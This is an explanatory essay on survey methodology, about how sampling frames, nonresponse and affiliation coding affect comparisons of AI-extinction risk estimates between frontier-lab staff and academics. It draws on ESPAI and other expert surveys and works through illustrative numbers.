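# Comparing AI risk estimates from lab and non-lab researchers: sampling, nonresponse and affiliation coding

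## What is compared, and which surveys supply the numbers

Several surveys ask artificial intelligence (AI) researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The probability a respondent gives is a risk estimate. It is a personal judgement about an event without precedent, so nobody can check it against past cases. The best-known source of these estimates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

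Many readers want to compare these answers between researchers at frontier labs and everyone else, including academics. Frontier labs ("labs" for short) are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Published results are usually split more coarsely, into academia and industry, where industry includes any private employer of AI researchers.

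There are three common reasons for wanting the comparison. Lab staff may know more, since they work with systems that outsiders have not seen. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all the participants from frontier companies reported regular internal discussion of AI that improves itself, while academics often said they had hardly considered it. (That is a difference in attention, which need not be a difference in risk estimates.)

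People's views may also affect whether they take a job at a lab, stay or leave. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, summarises video interviews with current and former lab employees. In the interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly lowered the risk, and Jeffrey Ladish says he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight.

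Lab staff also have money at stake. In the same interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. It isn't obvious whether this incentive would raise or lower the risk that employees report. An employee might play the danger down to keep regulators away, or play it up because a dangerous product sounds powerful. So even with perfect measurement, a gap between the groups would have several possible explanations, and the absence of a gap could result from two of these influences cancelling out.

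### The 2023 round of ESPAI

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 of the addresses bounced or failed. In October 2023 they received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. They offered each participant $50 or an equivalent reward, and the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk.

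Two kinds of question mentioned extinction. The first went to all respondents. They were asked to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The second kind asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It had three versions, and the software randomly gave each respondent one of them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025) explains that each version has far fewer than 2,778 answers because most respondents never saw it, and that very few of those who saw it skipped it.

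| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the general version, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

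In an appendix, Grace and colleagues split the answers by workplace. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% to extinction and 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. The medians differed only for the two positive outcomes. Industry respondents gave 12.75% to "extremely good" and 30% to "on balance good", while academic respondents gave 10% and 25%.

That near-equality is the comparison most readers see. How informative it is depends on who received invitations, who responded, how the team sorted respondents into groups, and which differences between the groups a median can show.

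### Why the median and the mean are so far apart

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question. Most answers were low, but a few were very high, and these raised the mean much more than the median.

In an invented sample of eleven answers (0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 75%), the median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%. The mean depends heavily on a few people, with the two highest answers supplying 125 of the 179 points in the total. If the highest answer rose from 75% to 95%, the mean would rise to 18.1% and the median would stay at 5%. Even in a group of a hundred, one person who switches from 5% to 95% raises the mean by 0.9 percentage points.

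(On the "extremely bad" outcome the 2023 mean was only 9%, with the same median of 5%. Respondents there had to make five probabilities add up to 100%, which may have held back the highest answers.)

The median has the opposite weakness. People answer in round numbers, so many responses are exactly 5% or 10%, and the median stays at one of those values until enough answers change, then jumps. The three versions of the extinction question in the table show this. The loss-of-control version has double the median of the general version, yet the shares of respondents answering 10% or above are close, at 51% and 47% respectively. With samples of that size, the four-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so chance differences in who received each version could nearly account for it. Loss of control is also only one way AI advances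 could cause extinction, so its probability should be the lower of the two.

The newest round shows the same jump over time. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the fourth ESPAI, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The median on the general extinction question doubled from 5% the year before to 10%, but the mean rose only about two points, to 18.3%. With all three versions of the question pooled, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% when the 2023 figures in the table are pooled the same way.

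The industry and academic medians can therefore both be 5% even if the two groups answered quite differently. If 30% of one group and 48% of the other gave estimates of 10% or more, and most of the rest said 5%, both medians would still be 5%. Grace and colleagues give the two extinction medians without group sizes or a margin of error, so a reader cannot tell from them how much the groups' answers could differ.

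### The vocabulary, in one invented case

Suppose 10,000 people do AI research, 1,000 of them at frontier labs and 9,000 elsewhere, and a survey team wants to describe the views of this whole group, the *target population*. No register of them exists, so the team collects names from recent conference papers and draws the people it invites from that list, the *sampling frame*. The list has 9,000 names, of which 600 are lab researchers and 8,400 are others, so it misses 40% of the lab researchers and about 7% of everyone else. If the missing people think differently from those on the list, the results will have *coverage error*, meaning they will be off even if everyone invited replies.

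The team invites all 9,000 people, and 1,800 take the survey. The *response rate* is the share of eligible invited people who answered, here 20%. It depends on who is counted in the denominator. ESPAI's 2023 rate of 15% leaves out the addresses that bounced, and including them would lower it to just under 14%. *Unit nonresponse* is when someone never takes the survey, as with the other 7,200 people here. *Item nonresponse* is when someone takes it but skips a particular question. For simplicity, this example assumes that nobody skips any.

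Now suppose that exactly half of the researchers in each group, both on and off the list, are "concerned", meaning they would put the risk at 10% or more. Outside the labs, concerned and unconcerned researchers answer equally often, 840 out of 4,200 in each case. Inside the labs, 80 of 300 concerned researchers answer, compared with 40 of 300 unconcerned ones. A survey has *concern-driven self-selection* when people answer more or less often because of how worried they are. The *selection ratio*, r, is the response rate of concerned people divided by that of unconcerned people. Here r is 1 outside the labs and 2 inside them.

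The team then finds that 80 of its 120 lab respondents (67%) are concerned, compared with 50% of the others. The gap is 17 points, even though the two groups hold the same views.

The last decision is *affiliation coding*, the rule for assigning each respondent to the lab or the non-lab group. Suppose 60 of the 1,680 non-lab respondents are professors who also hold a post at a lab (a *dual affiliation*), and half of these are concerned. If the team moves these 60 to the lab group, that group grows to 180 people, of whom 61% are concerned, and the non-lab group stays at 50%. This reassignment alone shrinks the gap from 17 points to 11.

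### An error in a level and an error in a difference

Readers can use these surveys to estimate what AI researchers as a whole think, or to check whether two groups of them think differently. In the invented case, the overall estimate is very accurate, since 920 of the 1,800 respondents (51%) are concerned, against a true figure of 50%. But the same responses give a badly wrong picture of how the two groups differ.

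The arithmetic is short. Let *w* be the labs' share of the respondents, and let *e*_lab and *e*_non be the errors in the two groups' figures. If *w* matches the labs' share of the population, or if the groups' true figures are equal as they are here, then

- error in the overall level = *w* × *e*_lab + (1 − *w*) × *e*_non
- error in the difference = *e*_lab − *e*_non

Lab researchers make up 120 of the 1,800 respondents, so *w* is about 0.07. A 17-point error in the lab figure therefore shifts the overall level by only about one point, but it shifts the difference between lab and non-lab researchers by the full 17. If the lab group were smaller, the same error would shift the overall level less and the difference just as much.

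Most published defences of ESPAI concern the level of its risk estimates. AI Impacts, for instance, addresses the worry that unconcerned people quit partway through or skip the extinction questions. About 5% of participants did not finish the survey, and about 5% of those who finished skipped the extinction question they were shown. Even if all of these people were among the least concerned, the true median would sit at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. This is a good argument, and it suits AI Impacts' stated purpose for the survey, which is to refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the true median is 4% or 8%.

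Grace and colleagues likewise list the agreement between industry and academic researchers among their reasons for thinking that most AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk. Rough agreement is enough to support that claim, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the two groups see the risk alike. The survey team's check of non-respondents found that industry researchers were markedly less common among those who answered than among those who didn't. This does little harm to the overall median if the two groups hold similar views, but someone comparing the groups is trying to find out whether they do.

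An error that shifts both groups' estimates equally makes each estimate wrong but doesn't change the gap between them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that the framing of ESPAI's extinction questions shapes the result. If the wording added ten points to everyone's answer, the headline figure of 5% would be badly wrong, but the gap between industry and academia would stay the same. A critic who rejects the 5% could therefore still accept the comparison, provided that the wording affects both groups equally.

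When the two groups have answered different questions, the effect of wording does not cancel out of the comparison, and the resulting error can be enormous. Grace and colleagues cite work by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of extinction-level risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw example odds of rare events gave far lower estimates.

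Many of the insiders' risk estimates available to readers have this defect because they come from interviews and public posts. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026) quotes Nanda's figure of at least 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three more. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The general ESPAI question sets no deadline and no such condition, and it counts permanent disempowerment along with extinction. Subtracting its 5% from any of these figures would therefore capture differences between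 the questions as well as differences between the people.

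## Choosing whom to invite

The industry respondents behind ESPAI's near-equal medians had all recently published a paper at one of six venues. Many people at frontier labs never publish at these venues. Survey teams can use other sampling frames, each of which reaches a different part of a lab.

| Sampling frame | Lab staff it tends to reach | Lab staff it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conference author list | Researchers who publish in peer-reviewed venues | Engineers, people on unpublished projects, recent hires |
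| Staff list circulated by an inside contact | Anyone the contact includes, published or not | Teams the contact leaves out, and any lab without a willing contact |
| Recruited expert panel | Well-known people willing to answer repeatedly | Junior and little-known staff |
| Event attendees | Staff drawn to the event's subject | Staff with no interest in that subject |
| Personal networks | Friends and former colleagues of the survey team | Staff outside the team's circle |

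### From 21,800 names to 18,459 addresses

Grace and colleagues had working email addresses for 18,459 of the roughly 21,800 authors on the 2023 ESPAI list, so about 15% of the listed authors had no chance to answer or refuse.

A loss of that size does little harm if it is spread evenly across researchers, but it may not be. An email address printed in a paper often stops working when its owner changes employer, which AI researchers do often. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new doctorates go straight into industry. A doctoral student who published in 2022 and joined a lab the next summer might have had a dead university address by October 2023. If the address still worked, she would have received the invitation, but a team that took her affiliation from the paper would have counted her as an academic.

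The bigger gap is among people who were never on the list. An engineer who maintains a training cluster may go years without being an author on anything, as may a researcher whose company keeps their results private or a programmer hired from an ordinary software firm. Some lab staff publish their work only on the company's website.

Sampling frames built on first authors are narrower still. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rank research priorities in AI reliability and security. They mainly invited the first authors of key publications in each area, plus some experienced co-authors. When a paper has dozens of authors, this rule will leave out most of the engineers.

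Grace and colleagues tested one aspect of their sampling frame, the choice of venues. In 2022 they wrote to authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, choosing a random half because they were sharing the collected addresses with another survey. In 2023 they wrote to all the authors they could find at six venues. The 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, which is decent evidence that the choice of venue matters little. It doesn't show whether authors differ from non-authors, since every respondent in both years was an author.

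### How much the labs publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a four-author paper with two OpenAI authors counts as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, Google DeepMind (which here includes the rest of Google) produced 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62.

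Google therefore accounts for about 88% of the three companies' output. If authors are distributed across the companies roughly as papers are, most "lab" respondents in an author-based survey will be Google employees, and findings about labs will mostly reflect Google. Google's share of a conference list is probably higher than 88%, because the OpenAI and Anthropic counts include research posts that appeared only on the companies' own websites.

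Strauss and colleagues had to collect those posts separately because OpenAlex, the open database that supplied the rest of their papers, contained nothing from Anthropic. A survey team that searched OpenAlex for Anthropic authors would have found no one to invite. Strauss and colleagues' dataset also lacked the final version of one of OpenAI's most cited papers, which has about 13,000 citations.

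The labs may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues see some evidence of a general decline between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They say this fall may be because the company is holding work back from competitors or because it has shifted from pure research towards its Gemini products.

Studies of industry as a whole also found recent declines at AI conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that, at five AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers at top conferences grew from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, despite a decline after 2020. According to the study, this decline need not mean companies are doing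 less research, since they can release it as preprints (papers posted online without peer review). A survey team that samples from conference lists would still miss researchers who only post preprints.

Industry respondents may not be comparable across rounds of an author survey. If a lab stops publishing its most commercially sensitive work, the people doing that work drop out of the sampling frame, and the industry median could change even if no researcher's estimate does.

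All these figures are counts of papers. To work out what share of each lab's research staff a sample of authors would cover, a survey team would need to know how many the lab employs and how many of them appeared as authors in the relevant year. Sixty-four papers could come from most of a small research group or from a small fraction of a large one.

### How large the error can be

Let *u* be the share of a group that the frame leaves out. The group's true figure is a weighted average of the people on the list and the people off it:

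true figure = (1 − *u*) × (figure for those covered) + *u* × (figure for those left out)

Subtracting this from the figure for those covered gives

coverage error = *u* × (figure for those covered − figure for those left out)

Suppose a lab has 900 research staff, of whom 300 publish. Of those who publish, 150 (50%) put the risk at 10% or more, as do 210 (35%) of the other 600. The true figure for the lab is therefore 360 out of 900, or 40%. A survey that invited only the staff who publish would give 50%, even if everyone replied. The formula gives the same 10-point error, because two-thirds of the staff don't publish and the two groups differ by 15 points.

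Suppose the true figure among academics is also 40%, and that published academics are likewise 15 points more concerned than unpublished ones, but the author list covers 90% of them. Because the list misses only a tenth of academics, the survey overstates their figure by a tenth of 15 points and shows 41.5%. The survey would then show 50% at the lab and 41.5% at the universities, a gap of 8.5 points even though the true figures are the same. Inviting more people from the same list would make the estimate of that gap more precise but would not reduce its bias.

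The direction of the error in a real lab is unknown. There is some reason to think an author list would overstate concern. Publishing safety research reveals less to competitors than publishing the methods behind a lab's next model, and Strauss and colleagues classed 16% of corporate papers as safety and reliability work, against 12% of academic ones. If safety staff publish more than their colleagues and also worry more, authors will be more worried than the lab as a whole. But plenty of safety work also goes unpublished, and nobody has compared the risk estimates of publishing and non-publishing staff at the same lab.

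Without such a comparison, the data only loosely limit the share of all staff who could be concerned. In the invented lab, a third of staff publish, and half of those are concerned. If none of the other staff were concerned, the true figure would be 17%, and if all of them were, it would be 83%. Nobody expects either extreme, but to claim a coverage error below three points, a team would have to assume that the figures for publishing and non-publishing staff are within 4.5 points of each other.

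### Reaching staff through people they know

Contacts inside an organisation can circulate a survey to staff who appear on no author list, such as engineers and unpublished researchers. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distributed his 2021 survey this way, through contacts at each organisation.

Recruiting through a contact at a lab lets the contact decide who is sampled. If she works on safety and forwards the link to her own team, the sampling frame is the safety team, even if the survey team later describes it differently. Forwarding also means that nobody knows how many people saw the link. A careful survey team would ask the contact for the number of research staff in each department, then have her send individual links to all of them or to a random selection.

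Recruiting through personal networks can miss labs almost entirely. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of forecasts about conscious AI, recruited participants through research groups, academic networks, policy organisations and professional contacts, and by writing to authors in the field. Of its 67 participants, 27 worked in academia and two in industry. That mix may suit a survey about digital minds, since few companies employ people to study them, but it rules out any comparison by employer.

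Events attract people who are interested in their subject. The 2026 Summit on Existential Security brought together leading figures from the communities that work on AI safety and existential risk, and the published answers to its February survey come from 59 respondents. A lab employee appears among them only if she belonged to those communities, filled in the survey and consented to publication. Colleagues who think the subject is overblown had little reason to attend. The results describe a community that includes some lab staff, and comparing them with the answers of ESPAI's academic respondents would mostly measure the difference between people who work on AI risk and people who don't.

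### When the group and the route are the same thing

Many surveys combine several of these frames, which can improve coverage but creates a new problem if different groups enter the sample through different frames.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of the addresses belonged to NeurIPS authors. Field added around 100 doctoral students in machine learning and roughly 20 of his LinkedIn connections. He also wrote to safety researchers who had taken part in ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship he was affiliated with. These participants make up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

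Participants rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, far below academics at 3.27 and industry staff at 3.57.

Most of those safety researchers differ from the academics both in their job and in having been reached through a fellowship. An AI safety fellowship selects people who already take the subject seriously, so a safety researcher on the NeurIPS list might be less worried than a fellow. If, hypothetically, safety researchers reached through NeurIPS had averaged 2.4, about half of the 1.7-point gap would come from the job and half from the route. Field's averages are consistent with that split, but also with the route making no difference, so the two influences are *confounded*. To separate them, a survey needs a reasonable number of safety researchers from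 the author list and of other kinds of researcher from the fellowship.

The groups are also tiny. All nine averages that Field reports for safety researchers are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, rounded), which suggests that each average comes from seven people. The industry averages are likewise consistent with 14 people.

Field's comparison between industry and academia is less confounded, since most people in both groups probably came from the NeurIPS list. But people tend to answer an acquaintance more readily than a stranger, so those LinkedIn connections may be overrepresented, and even a few would make up a large share of a group of 14. The 0.3-point gap between the two groups is also smaller than its standard error of about 0.36. The survey doesn't isolate frontier labs either, because its industry category covers engineers and researchers at any company.

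For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25, including seven current and four former employees of frontier companies. Seven participants came from a literature search, eight from conference workshops, and ten through professional connections and recommendations from earlier participants. The table of participants lists each person's type of employer and role but not how they were recruited, so readers can't tell how many of the 11 current and former lab staff came through the team's own network.

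The entry conditions also differed. Working at a frontier lab was enough to qualify, while other researchers needed published work on AI that improves itself. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth even though the publication requirement may have selected unusually engaged ones, so if anything the requirement probably made the divide look smaller than it is. The recommendations could have made the divide look larger, since people tend to know colleagues who share their interests, although the team did ask for names of people who might disagree.

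### A hand-picked panel

The Forecasting Research Institute takes another approach with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts forecasting questions to the same people every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe "a carefully chosen panel of 339 experts". The institute selects people for their standing in a field, inviting highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, influential policy specialists and key technical staff at AI companies. At launch, 76 of the 339 worked in industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

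Selection by reputation can reach senior lab staff who would ignore a mass email. But an ordinary lab engineer has no known chance of selection, so the 20 do not statistically represent their employers' staff.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys and suggests that LEAP addresses some of these weaknesses by questioning a consistent panel repeatedly. Repeated questioning helps to separate real changes of mind from noise, but it doesn't improve coverage, because people the institute didn't recruit at the start are still missing from later rounds.

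LEAP's published results do not give separate figures for the labs. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the late 2025 survey, gives figures for experts as a whole, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and the public. The institute did compare industry members with computer scientists, economists and policy staff across the first three surveys. Of 408 pairwise comparisons between these groups, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, not many more than chance would produce.

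That result is weaker evidence about labs than it looks. The questions were about AI progress, not extinction, and lab staff make up only 26% of the industry group. If they differed from the rest of the group by 20 points, the group's average would move by about five points.

Reporting lab staff separately would not fix this at the panel's present size. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 industry professionals answered that round. If lab staff took part at the same rate as the other industry professionals, they made up about 15 of the 57, and a percentage based on 15 people has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points.

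### What over-sampling lab staff would take

To draw a *stratified* sample, a survey team divides the target population into groups (strata), then picks people at random within each one. *Over-sampling* means inviting a larger share of a small stratum so that it yields enough answers to analyse.

This example uses the same invented population of 1,000 lab researchers and 9,000 others, but now the team has complete lists, can send 2,000 invitations and gets a 15% response from both groups. If it invites the same share of each group, it writes to 200 lab researchers and 1,800 others and receives 30 and 270 answers. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is then about 19 percentage points. If it instead invites all 1,000 lab researchers and 1,000 of the others, it receives 150 answers from each group, and the margin falls to about 11 points.

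The team has to weight the answers before it reports an overall figure, because each lab respondent represents about 7 researchers and each other respondent represents 60. If 60% of the lab respondents and 40% of the rest are concerned, the unweighted figure is 50%, but the weighted estimate for the whole population is 42%. The team can compare the two groups without weighting, provided everyone within a stratum had the same chance of being selected.

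Collecting the data is harder than calculating the weights. The team needs to know who works at a lab before it sends the invitations, and it needs a headcount for each lab to calculate the weights. Only the labs can supply a full staff list. Without their help, a team could combine conference papers, preprints, the contributor lists in model reports and professional networking profiles, then remove duplicates. The combined list would still miss people, though fewer than an author list alone.

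Each lab also needs its own stratum, or Google staff will dominate the lab sample. It would be sensible to divide each lab again into publishing and non-publishing staff. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar for research topics, inviting 45 more experts in areas with few responses after their first 470 invitations. For a comparison of risk estimates, it is safer to fix the targets in advance, so that nobody can choose extra people after seeing early results.

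If the team improves lab coverage by using company lists but finds academics through conference papers, only the lab group will include people who never publish. This is the same kind of confounding as Field's. The cleanest design uses staff lists for both groups, with the academic lists coming from university departments. If that isn't possible, the team can ask every respondent whether they published at one of the chosen venues in the past year, then report the gap in risk estimates between lab staff and academics both for all respondents and for those who published.

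## Measuring who did not answer

A complete staff list would give everyone at a lab a chance to answer, but most researchers who receive one of these surveys don't respond. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, about 85% didn't. We can tell from the response rate how many people are missing, but not what they think.

### Six response rates from one survey

Grace and colleagues report a 15% response rate for 2023, which they calculated by dividing the number of people who took the survey by the number of working email addresses. They could also have counted only the 2,650 people who finished, or divided by a larger number.

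| Denominator | All 2,778 respondents | The 2,650 who finished |
|---|---|---|
| 18,459 working addresses | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| 20,066 addresses found | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| About 21,800 listed authors | 12.7% | 12.2% |

The top row shows how willing people were to answer when the invitation reached them. The bottom row shows what share of the full author list answered. Many survey teams use the definitions of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which has six response rate formulas. The strictest counts only completed questionnaires as responses and keeps everyone who might be eligible in the denominator. Under that formula, the 2023 rate is about 12%, because authors whose emails bounced are still part of the group the survey describes and so stay in the denominator.

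Whether partial responses are counted can change which survey round has the higher response rate. With them, the rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. But only 536 of the 738 people who began the 2022 survey finished it, so the rate for completed questionnaires was about 12% that year, compared with about 14% in 2023.

Portfolio gives the fourth ESPAI's response rate as 10%, but the survey team later removed people it had invited by mistake, which cut the number of responses from 2,052 to the 1,580 in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The rate among eligible researchers depends on how many people were invited by mistake. If they answered as often as everyone else, there were about 4,600 of them, and the rate is still 10%. If they were less likely to answer, the rate is above 10%. If the only people invited by mistake were the 472 who answered and were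 then removed, the rate is 8%.

Other surveys of AI researchers have had both higher and lower response rates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues. AI Impacts compares its own work with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) asked conference authors how they check citations when they review papers, which has little to do with extinction risk.

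| Survey | Responses | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 2,652 people contacted | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | about 4,300 people contacted | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 18,459 working addresses | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2,052 | 19,874 addresses | 10% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 | 6,323 people in the target population | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | about 4,250 | roughly 100,000 people | 4% |
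| *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification*, authors at the AAAI conference | 98 | 3,445 people contacted | 3% |

(The 4,300 and the figures for O'Donovan and colleagues are back-calculated from published percentages.)

The percentages in this table have different denominators, so small gaps between them mean little. Michael and colleagues' 5% is a share of everyone they wanted to describe, including any they never reached. If the 19,874 addresses for 2024 include some that bounced, the comparable figure for 2023 is 13.8%.

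Grace and colleagues defend their 15% response rate by citing Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate was 26%, but larger invitation lists tended to have lower rates, and the analysis predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Surveys of scientists also often get fewer replies. So 15% is respectable for a survey of this kind, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the team collected responses poorly. However, a survey with a typical response rate can still have a large bias.

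### How missing answers turn into error

The error that unit nonresponse causes in a group's figure is

nonresponse bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure)

Suppose 15% of a group answers a survey, and 40% of those who answer are concerned, compared with 30% of those who don't. The true figure for the group is 31.5%, so the survey overstates concern by 8.5 points (0.85 × 10). If 40% of both respondents and nonrespondents were concerned, the bias would be zero at any response rate. A survey with a 60% response rate would have a larger bias, 12 points, if the two groups differed by 30 points.

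A low response rate increases the bias caused by any given difference between respondents and non-respondents, but it isn't evidence that the two groups differ. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva's meta-analysis, *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), covered 59 studies that had some way of learning about non-respondents, such as official records. They found that a survey's nonresponse rate was a poor guide to the size of its bias. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey. The ESPAI sample could therefore be nearly unbiased on when AI will write a bestselling novel and badly biased on extinction, or the reverse.

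Raising the response rate can make an estimate worse. For example, a survey might go to 1,000 researchers, half of whom are concerned. If 75 from each half answer, the response rate is 15% and the estimate is 50%, which is correct. If a reminder that mentions extinction then brings in 50 more concerned researchers and 10 more unconcerned ones, the response rate rises to 21%, but the estimate rises to about 60%.

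Without assumptions about the non-respondents, a survey can only give a range for the true share. If 15% of a group answer and 40% of them are concerned about AI risk, the concerned respondents make up 6% of the whole group. The true share is 6% if no non-respondents are concerned and 91% if all of them are. The width of this range equals the nonresponse rate, here 85 points, so inviting more people does not narrow it.

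Neither end of that range is plausible, so it helps to ask how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn a particular finding. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to the "extremely bad" long-run outcome. The median for all invited researchers would fall below 5% only if fewer than about 48.6% of non-respondents would give an answer that high, roughly nine points below the respondents' figure. A difference of that size is quite possible. AI Impacts calculated that the median would hold even in the worst case, but that calculation covered only people who quit or skipped the question, who are few compared with those who never began.

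The falling response rate also makes the trend since 2023 harder to interpret. Suppose that no researcher's view changed, but a third of those who would have answered in 2023 stopped answering, lowering the response rate from 15% to 10%. If 39% of those dropouts would have given an estimate of at least 10%, their absence alone would produce the observed rise from 47% to 51% in the pooled share giving such estimates. There's no evidence that this happened, but a modest change in who answers could account for the whole rise.

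### ESPAI's check on its non-respondents

Survey teams can often look up where non-respondents work, though not what they think about extinction. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, and they concluded that most groups responded at similar rates.

The main exception was people working in industry, who were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference the team found.

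The 61% is a ratio of two shares, and turning it into response rates takes one more number. Suppose, as an illustration, that 30% of non-respondents work in industry. Then 18.3% of respondents do (0.61 × 30%). Applying both shares to the full survey gives these counts, with academics and everyone else outside industry grouped together:

| | Answered | Did not answer | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
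| Industry | 508 | 4,704 | 10% |
| Academia and other | 2,270 | 10,977 | 17% |

The assumed 30% turns out not to affect the industry rate. If 20% or 40% of non-respondents worked in industry, the industry rate would still be about 10%, and the rate for everyone else would be 16% or 18%. Chance matters somewhat more. If the people the team looked up were simple random samples, the 95% interval around the 61% would run from about 48% to 78%, which corresponds to an industry response rate between 8% and 12%. So it is fairly safe to say that industry researchers answered less often. (Why they did is a separate matter, and some of the reasons may be particular to lab staff.)

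AI Impacts reports that women responded at about 66% of the overall response rate and people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia at 84%. Industry researchers responded at about 65% of the overall rate, so women were nearly as underrepresented.

Neither of these other gaps can have moved the headline result far in the direction critics suspect. Women made up about a tenth of the invited researchers and responded at 66% of the overall rate, so they would be about 6.6% of respondents, 3.4 points too few. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. If the share of women giving at least 10% were 15 points lower than the share of men, having too few women would have raised the overall figure by about half a point. People with Asian undergraduate degrees gave higher median risk estimates than others, so having too few of them lowers the overall estimate.

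Most surveys of AI researchers don't attempt this much, and Grace and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a result that complicates their own comparison. However, the 10% response rate is for industry as a whole, and the rate at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could be much higher or lower. The check also compares only the make-up of the two samples, so it doesn't show whether industry researchers who answered have similar views to those who didn't.

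That second question matters much more than the difference in response rates. Call *g* the respondents' figure minus the non-respondents' figure within a group. The nonresponse error in the gap between industry and academia is then

(1 − industry response rate) × *g*_industry − (1 − academic response rate) × *g*_academia

Suppose 10% of industry researchers and 17% of academics respond to a survey, with everyone outside industry counted as academic. If respondents are 10 points more concerned than non-respondents in both groups, the survey overstates concern by 9 points in industry and 8.3 points in academia, so the estimated gap between the groups is off by only 0.7 points. If respondents are instead 20 points more concerned in industry and 10 points more concerned in academia, the estimated gap is off by 9.7 points. The comparison can therefore remain accurate even when response rates are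 quite different, provided that respondents differ from non-respondents by a similar amount in both groups. If they don't, the comparison can be wrong even when response rates are equal.

### What weighting can repair

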